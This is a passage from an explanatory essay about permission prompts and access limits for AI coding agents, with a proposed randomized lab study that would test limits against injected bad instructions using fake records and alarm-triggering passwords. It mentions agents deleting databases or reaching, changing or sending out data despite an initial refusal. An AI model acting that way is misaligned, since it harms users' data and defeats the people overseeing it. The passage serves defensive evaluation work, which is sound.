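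But trusting a folder is a broad decision, and people usually make it before they have read the files. The later prompt is meant to let them decide about one particular action. If it describes that action wrongly, a developer can approve something she would have refused, however closely she reads the prompt. Only the vendor can correct the description, and it can do so for every user at once. Anthropic's own evidence also shows that users approve nearly every prompt, so their approval is a weak basis for shifting responsibility to them.

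The developer is still responsible for the access she gives an agent. Connecting it to a live database with an unrestricted password is unwise, however well she words the prompt. Employers can set limits that individual developers can't remove, and the company that hosts the database can require confirmation for deletions. After an accident, more than one of these parties may have to change something.

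Official guidance mostly covers agents in general, so software teams still have to turn it into settings for branches, test databases and pipelines. Anthropic refers companies to guidance on adopting agentic AI from six agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre and including its American and British counterparts. NIST, the American standards agency, has a project on how agents prove their identity and what they may do. NVIDIA gives more specific advice, based on its security team's experience of attacking AI systems. It says companies must block connections to arbitrary sites, changes outside the project folder, and changes to configuration files anywhere, including inside the project.

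### Finding out whether limits hold

An independent laboratory could give agents the same multi-file tasks under different limits, assigned at random. Some agents would have the developer's full access, others the product's default settings, and others only the access an engineer judged necessary for the task. The laboratory would record how many tasks the agents finished, how long people spent setting up the limits and approving exceptions, and whether people turned the limits off. If agents finished 60% of tasks with full access and 55% with narrow access, the laboratory would need about 1,500 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

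The test environment would contain fake customer records, fake passwords that triggered an alarm when used, and a disposable database. Researchers would include all three kinds of bad instruction and measure what the agent reached, changed or sent out, even if it had refused at first. They would need to vary the attacks, because a limit that stops one trick 300 times may fail against a different one. Even if 300 independent attacks all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 1%.

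Companies could also learn more from their own systems. A team could delete a copy of its database without warning its staff, then time how long they take to restore it. After a real accident, it could publish which limits were on, which one failed, and what access the agent had that the task didn't require.
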